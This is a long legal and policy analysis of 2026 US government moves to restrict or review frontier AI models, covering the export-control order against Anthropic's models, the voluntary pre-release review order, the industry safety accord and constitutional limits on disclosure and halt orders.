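Users abroad lost the models without warning. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and the think tank CEPA argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. In the last few days of June, approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again, while most foreign organisations had access to neither model. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access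 as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

### How the order worked in law

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, can send one confidentially and with immediate effect, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. The chip letters dealt with sales to particular customers or to China, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

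Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called this an odd basis for shutting out all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in any country, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the published parts of the letter.

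The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, for example by informing a company that it needs a licence. The June letter fits that description, but the provision applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

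### Whether a chatbot's reply is an export

Both provisions cover exports and similar transfers, so the order was lawful only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as one. Sending the weights abroad or giving a foreign employee direct access to them would probably count, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein thought export law applied most clearly to the weights, but pointed out that a control on them would affect only Anthropic's staff, possibly including the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send a question to a model running on a server in a data centre and get text back.

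#### Cloud services

If the customer is in Berlin, only the text crosses a border, not the model. BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules, provided the supplier did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 take that position and were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that existing law did not go that far. The bill isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt. Commerce would have more trouble explaining away the bureau's own opinions.

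#### Release and deemed exports

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian student in Boston, for example, is an export to Canada. The dispute is over what "release" means. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the person has to learn something about the underlying technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and theoretical or potential access is not one. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argued that someone chatting with Fable sees none of its weights, architecture or source code, and that calling the exchange a release is "a considerable stretch".

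#### Distillation and object code

Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model's answers gradually gives away the technology. In a process called distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The regulations deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation shouldn't make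 a chat with a model a release. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code to another country can still be an export. Distillation also takes far more queries than most customers ever send, so limiting query volume would address it more directly than banning every foreign user.

#### The reply as technology

Rozenshtein suggested a way to apply the regulations without deciding whether a user had gained access to the model's inner workings. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use items they already control, such as certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a user in Tehran working instructions for building one of those items, the reply itself would arguably be controlled technology, and Anthropic would have sent it abroad.

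This theory fits only some replies, because most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled equipment. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their replies might help someone build. The dangerous replies also did not exist yet, so blocking them in advance looks like control over potential access, which BIS had said was not a release. Rozenshtein accepted that Commerce could justify a total ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters would not reliably catch the dangerous replies. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters were that unreliable.

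The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think rules designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" fit AI poorly. Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software already widely available to the public.

The theory about replies seems to be Commerce's strongest argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, such as one to keep controlled information out of answers to foreigners. Commerce could also have put a class of models on its public control list. The Biden administration had listed some model weights there, in a rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggested using the list's holding category, where BIS puts newly identified technologies. Other developers would then at least have known which abilities worried the government.

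In the nerve-agent case, Commerce could use its rules on chemical weapons instead of the provision on military intelligence. Those rules let Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to such weapons, wherever the buyer is. Commerce would still have to show that using a chatbot is an export, and it could not stop an American chemist from using the model in the United States.

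### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, was the first company to challenge the order in court. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. The company asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

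Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, partly because using a model is not a release. This kind of argument matters more than usual in export cases because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law American companies normally use to ask a judge to strike down an agency's arbitrary decision. A challenger therefore has to show that the department lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution, and showing that the decision was a bad one may not be enough.

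No judge decided the question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. Lutnick's claim that he could reimpose the controls is therefore untested. If he reimposed them for only a few weeks, the next case might also end without a ruling.

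### Other statutes a president could use

#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

This Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It suits AI better than export law does in one way, because the Treasury already uses it to stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment, an exception for "informational materials", bars the president from using the Act to block the flow of information across borders. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to stop the first Trump administration from banning new downloads of TikTok. The exception might also cover a chatbot's replies, which are mostly text, and Legion had already raised it in its complaint.

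The president would also need a declared emergency that covers the restriction. Executive Order 13873 declares one over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. It was written to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, so it would be a weak basis for restricting an American model. The Act also requires a foreign interest in the transaction, and there would be none if an American developer sold access to an American customer.

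#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government collect information about the industries that defence depends on. President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on this power to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order.

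The reporting power could help officials learn about a danger, but the Act has no clause for banning a product because it is unsafe. A president might try to reserve all of a model's capacity for defence work, which would leave none for the public. However, the Act allows control over civilian distribution only when a material is scarce and essential to defence, and a court could easily decide that such an order was really a ban. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

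#### Supply-chain exclusion

Some procurement laws let the government exclude a supplier that threatens national security. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in 2026. It had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In August a judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under one of these laws, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

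However, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon use the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. At the hearing, the judges had asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's models justified the designation and whether the Pentagon could have ended the relationship less intrusively, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

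Even a successful exclusion from government procurement leaves the model on the market. MeriTalk explained in April that defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it for anything else. Britain's Procurement Act has the same limit.

#### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. Unlike export controls, this power does not depend on the customer's nationality. But it is slow, because the commission must first investigate, then reach a settlement or prove its case. The commission would also have to argue that a developer treated consumers unfairly by selling a model that a criminal might use to hurt other people.

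## US government review of models before release

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. The order asks developers to let officials examine their most powerful models early, but taking part is voluntary and developers need no licence. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had held back a public launch at the government's request, and critics on both left and right argued that the United States was licensing AI models without a law.

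### The text of the order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

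The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark for measuring how well AI models can hack. After consulting CISA and White House advisers, the NSA's director decides whether a model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models under its own agreements with developers, has only a consulting role.

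Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Early access might let a partner such as a power company find and fix weaknesses in its systems before attackers can use the model. The order does not mention any wait between the release to partners and the public launch.

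The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Officials might still review some models with dangerous chemical capabilities, since the most capable models are often good at both, but the order does not tell them to test for chemical weapons.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not stop them from using other laws. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Commerce did not breach the order when it used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if officials kept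 a model for 40 days or started to treat the review as compulsory.

The order binds federal agencies, which answer to the president if they miss its deadlines. It does not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out, and it sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the review was too short. Companies that took part might face more probing questions about their training data and the results of their own attacks on their models. Their disclosures could also make federal systems a more attractive target for spies.

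### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before the launch. On 26 June, it released the models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, collects these statements. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank that published it.

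The request went further than the order. Officials made it before they had finished the voluntary framework, which was not due until 1 August. The order also describes a government review before trusted partners receive a model, but here the partners already had GPT-5.6, and the government was asking OpenAI to keep it from everyone else.

OpenAI described only a request, so it could lawfully have refused. But the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, and Conner argued that this was an implicit threat to every later launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acted under pressure from the administration. There is no way to know whether OpenAI would have agreed without the Anthropic case. It also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, including defence contracts.

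### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. The White House was to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to Britain because the White House had asked in September for new models to be kept from AISI. That request might have been part of the framework or a separate decision. A start-up that was not at the August meeting would also have trouble finding out whether its next model was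 covered.

### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
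- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls must cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the accord addresses the nerve-agent case better than the June order does. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, requires anyone to tell the government what the auditor found.

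The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it notes that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

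Trump signed another executive order the same day, but it deals only with terminology and places no duties on developers. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers the same systems, and existing statutes, regulations and contracts are unchanged, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to consider.

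A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

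These dates are voluntary, as is the accord, which Semafor described as "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, give it a narrow task and wait a year for the result without breaking its promise. A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a claim that it had misled customers or investors, but that claim would concern the false statement, and winning it would not take a dangerous model offline.

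### Whether this is licensing in all but name

The administration argues that cooperation protects the country without slowing its companies down. The June order credits America's lead in AI partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes a similar claim about scrapping President Biden's AI policies. Fortune reported that the White House described the June order as a way for developers to share models voluntarily so that the country could secure its critical infrastructure. On the day of the accord, Vance also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

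The administration deals with misuse mainly by punishing the people responsible. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, and Trump said in September that the authorities would "nab" those who used the models for harm. This may deter some criminals, but prosecution would do little good if the first misuse kills many people.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, Ball argued that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this analysis correct. Ball mainly complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball wrote that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable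 with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Conner also called the system "voluntary" in name only, but was more worried about political abuse. In Conner's hypothetical examples, a president gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model during an election and denies it to the other, or holds up one company's launch while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made the related argument that when government approval is the only thing a developer needs before it can earn revenue, officials can demand concessions, including limits on what a model may say.

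Conner accepts that officials may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive clear power to restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

Others see even an imperfect review as progress. BGR said people might disagree about the 30 days but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The Congressional Research Service noted that seeing a model before its public release could help agencies find weaknesses and ways it could be misused. Some of the criteria should also stay secret, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and show attackers what the government fears. But that does not explain why the administration has not published any rules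 on who can ask a company to delay a public launch, how long the delay can last or how the company can contest it.

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so this is not legally a licensing system. But if a company fears an export-control letter, a request to wait can have much the same effect as a refused licence. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get permission before release.

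In some ways the current arrangement is worse for developers than a licence would be. A licence applicant can usually read the standard, expect a decision and appeal a refusal. Passing the informal review also guarantees little, since Fable 5 had reportedly passed one before the launch.

### What a developer could do if told to wait

A developer would first ask whether it has received a request or an order, and under which law. If it is only a request, the developer can release the model. The Commerce Department could then respond within hours with an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic. A developer that had prepared nationality checks before the launch could still serve Americans, so it would be in a stronger position to refuse the request.

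A developer would find it difficult to sue over a request to delay a release. The executive order gives it no right to rely on, and the government would argue that the company had delayed by choice. The developer might claim that officials had coerced it into withholding protected speech, but whether a model counts as speech is unsettled, even for its weights, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). An export-control letter would be easier to challenge, because the developer could argue that using a model is not an export.

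The short delays also discourage lawsuits. OpenAI waited 12 days for the reported approval and Anthropic got Fable 5 back after 19, less time than most courts need to decide a case. A developer may do better to offer stronger safeguards and ask what else officials want, as Anthropic did. It can also tell the public who asked for the delay, as Altman did on the day of the limited release.

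## Constitutional limits on US orders to disclose, restrict or halt

A developer could challenge a US order in court on constitutional grounds by arguing that the order violated its rights, such as free speech or due process, or that the official who issued it had no authority to do so. A clear statute would defeat most claims about authority, but a developer can bring claims about its rights even when Congress has authorized the order.

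American courts have not decided whether the government can force a developer to take a model off the market, so lawyers reason from cases about pesticides, encryption, film censorship and, most recently, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Orders to disclose

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that compels speech usually faces strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

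The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply that exception to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. It reasoned that the notices did not describe the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject.

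A duty to report the date of an incident or the result of a test fits *Zauderer* fairly well, but a duty to say how dangerous a model is fits less well. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the law made companies state opinions on contested political questions. A few weeks earlier, the same court had ruled against a duty to assess how online services might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments would have stayed confidential. A duty to report only to a regulator may therefore still violate the First Amendment.

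A developer could compare a compulsory risk assessment to those reports. The government would reply that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a technical question, not a political one. That reply is convincing for measured abilities but weaker for predictions on which experts disagree, such as whether future models will escape human control. A statute that requires test results and methods is legally safer than one that requires the company's opinion.

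Elon Musk's company xAI is making some of these arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its claimed secrets too generally and that the law did not require it to express opinions. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win.

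#### Documents, inspections and tests

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does little to protect a company from a demand for documents. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency can demand records if its inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. It doesn't need evidence that anyone broke the law. An agency with subpoena power over AI developers could therefore demand a company's test records just to check that it was complying with the law.

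A company must have a chance to object to an order before officials punish it for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because owners could be arrested for refusing before a neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand. A law that let inspectors demand a model's weights immediately, without such a review, would have the same defect except in an emergency.

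Inspectors who want to enter a building without the owner's consent generally need a warrant, although they can get one under a neutral inspection plan without suspecting a particular company. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but the *Patel* majority counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. AI development would probably not be added to that list. The cases do not settle whether forced access to test a model is more like a subpoena or a physical search, so a cautious legislature would provide for review by a judge either way.

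A company cannot withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers people, not corporations. An engineer could refuse to testify about their own possible crime, but the company would still have to hand over its relevant records.

#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality. It found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted later, when it knew the agency could disclose it.

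Even a developer with a valid claim would normally get money, not an order blocking the disclosure. The value of the weights depends on keeping them from rivals, so the developer would lose little of it if the regulator kept them secret.

A developer might still object to a law that required it to disclose its secrets in order to sell its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. A developer would argue that its model is more like raisins than the pesticides in *Monsanto*. The government would argue the opposite, and evidence that the model could help someone make a nerve agent would strengthen its argument.

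### Whether a model is speech

An order to halt a model is harder to defend if the model counts as speech. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the rules were unconstitutional, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* left no binding precedent.

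Two other appeals courts also treated code as speech, but paid more attention to what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but that courts should consider its function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not the information it conveyed to programmers. That test is easier for the government to pass, requiring only an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

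Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. People write, read and discuss the algorithms, whereas nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher work for groups concerned about AI risks and favour legal restraints on dangerous models, but they acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the two may be impossible to separate. *Bernstein* gives their view of the weights only limited support, because the panel did not decide whether object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is speech.

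Whether a model's answers count as speech is just as unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether that would hold if the company left the choices to an AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

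Users have rights of their own. The Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. Mark and Scher called this perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting a model's answers. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, because it is human speech amplified by a tool. Shutting down a popular model would therefore raise a First Amendment question even if the developer had no speech rights in the answers.

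#### Whether a halt regulates conduct

The government would argue that a halt order targets a dangerous machine rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because prostitution took place there. The closure also stopped the sale of books, but the owners' First Amendment claim failed because the law targeted prostitution. By the same reasoning, the government could shut down an AI agent that breaks into hospital computers, even if the same model also writes essays.

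The government might win even if a court treated the shutdown as a restriction on speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was mainly worried about China collecting Americans' data and not about what the videos said.

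The developer's reply is better in the nerve-agent case, where the danger comes from what the model tells someone. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on helping terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Court applied a more demanding test because the help was advice, although the government still won. The developer would also argue that a shutdown blocks millions of harmless answers when a filter could block the dangerous ones. The government would then have to show that the filter did not work, for instance with a jailbreak that its testers could reliably repeat.

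The government would have a stronger case against a model that hacks than against one that explains chemistry, although the chemistry model might do more harm.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

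Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face this very strict test, which requires the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a system for approving model releases, which they consider an administrative restraint, closer to a licence.

Licensing speech is lawful only with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed the owner's conviction and set out what a censorship system must include. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, the censor can block the film only briefly before a judge rules, and a prompt final court decision must be available. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these safeguards, since it applied until further notice and left it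 to the company to go to court.

A law aimed at a model's hacking ability might not need the full *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require that procedure for permits to hold events in public parks, because the permit rules did not depend on what people said there. The city still needed clear standards, and courts had to be able to review its decisions, because an official with unlimited discretion could favour friends and punish critics.

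### Due process in an emergency

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government deprives someone of liberty or property. Courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden a fairer procedure would place on the government. Even in national security cases, a company can usually see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) to a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site. In August 2026 the court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

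In an emergency, a regulator can hold the hearing after issuing the order. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) may be the most useful precedent for a halt order. A federal law required inspectors to stop a mining operation immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the power because the law gave inspectors specific criteria and offered the mine's owner a quick review, including a response within five days to a request for temporary relief. A regulator could plausibly justify acting before a hearing if a model were already attacking power stations, but would have more difficulty if it had known about the danger for weeks.

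A short halt would probably not require compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

### Who may give the order

#### The president

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have followed, said that a president's power is greatest with Congress's support, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress has decided otherwise. A president who ordered a developer to stop selling a model would need to cite a statute.

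The June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release access invokes no statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that the order could not have created a compulsory permit system, and that courts would immediately have blocked an attempt to run one without plausible statutory backing.

#### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance, so citing a statute may not be enough to justify an order. Mark and Scher concluded that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models.

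In a related case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by 6–3 in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

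If an official claimed that an old emergency or export law gave them the power to shut down AI models, a developer could cite the tariff ruling in response. The comparison is imperfect, because the emergency Act does not mention tariffs but does let the president block or prohibit certain transactions, and export law expressly allows the government to forbid exports. A stronger argument is that using a chatbot is not an export, which is one reason Harvard Law Review called the legal backing for the order against Anthropic "novel and uncertain".

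#### Agency interpretations

Until 2024, judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that rule, so the Commerce Department's view of what counts as an export would no longer bind a court. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to decide which hacking abilities are dangerous enough to justify an order. Judges would then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly.

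#### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to fine an investment adviser for fraud, because juries traditionally decide fraud claims. An AI regulator that wanted to fine a developer for lying to investors about a model's safety would probably have to sue in federal court.

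A fine for missing a reporting deadline might not require a jury. In 1977 the Court let a workplace safety agency fine employers without a jury for breaking technical rules that had no equivalent in the common law. *Jarkesy* left that decision in place but read it narrowly. The jury right should not delay a halt order, because such an order resembles an injunction, which judges have always issued without juries.

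### Informal pressure

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) limits the pressure officials can put on a company without issuing an order. The gun-rights group claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group, and had hinted to one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official can try to persuade a company but cannot threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

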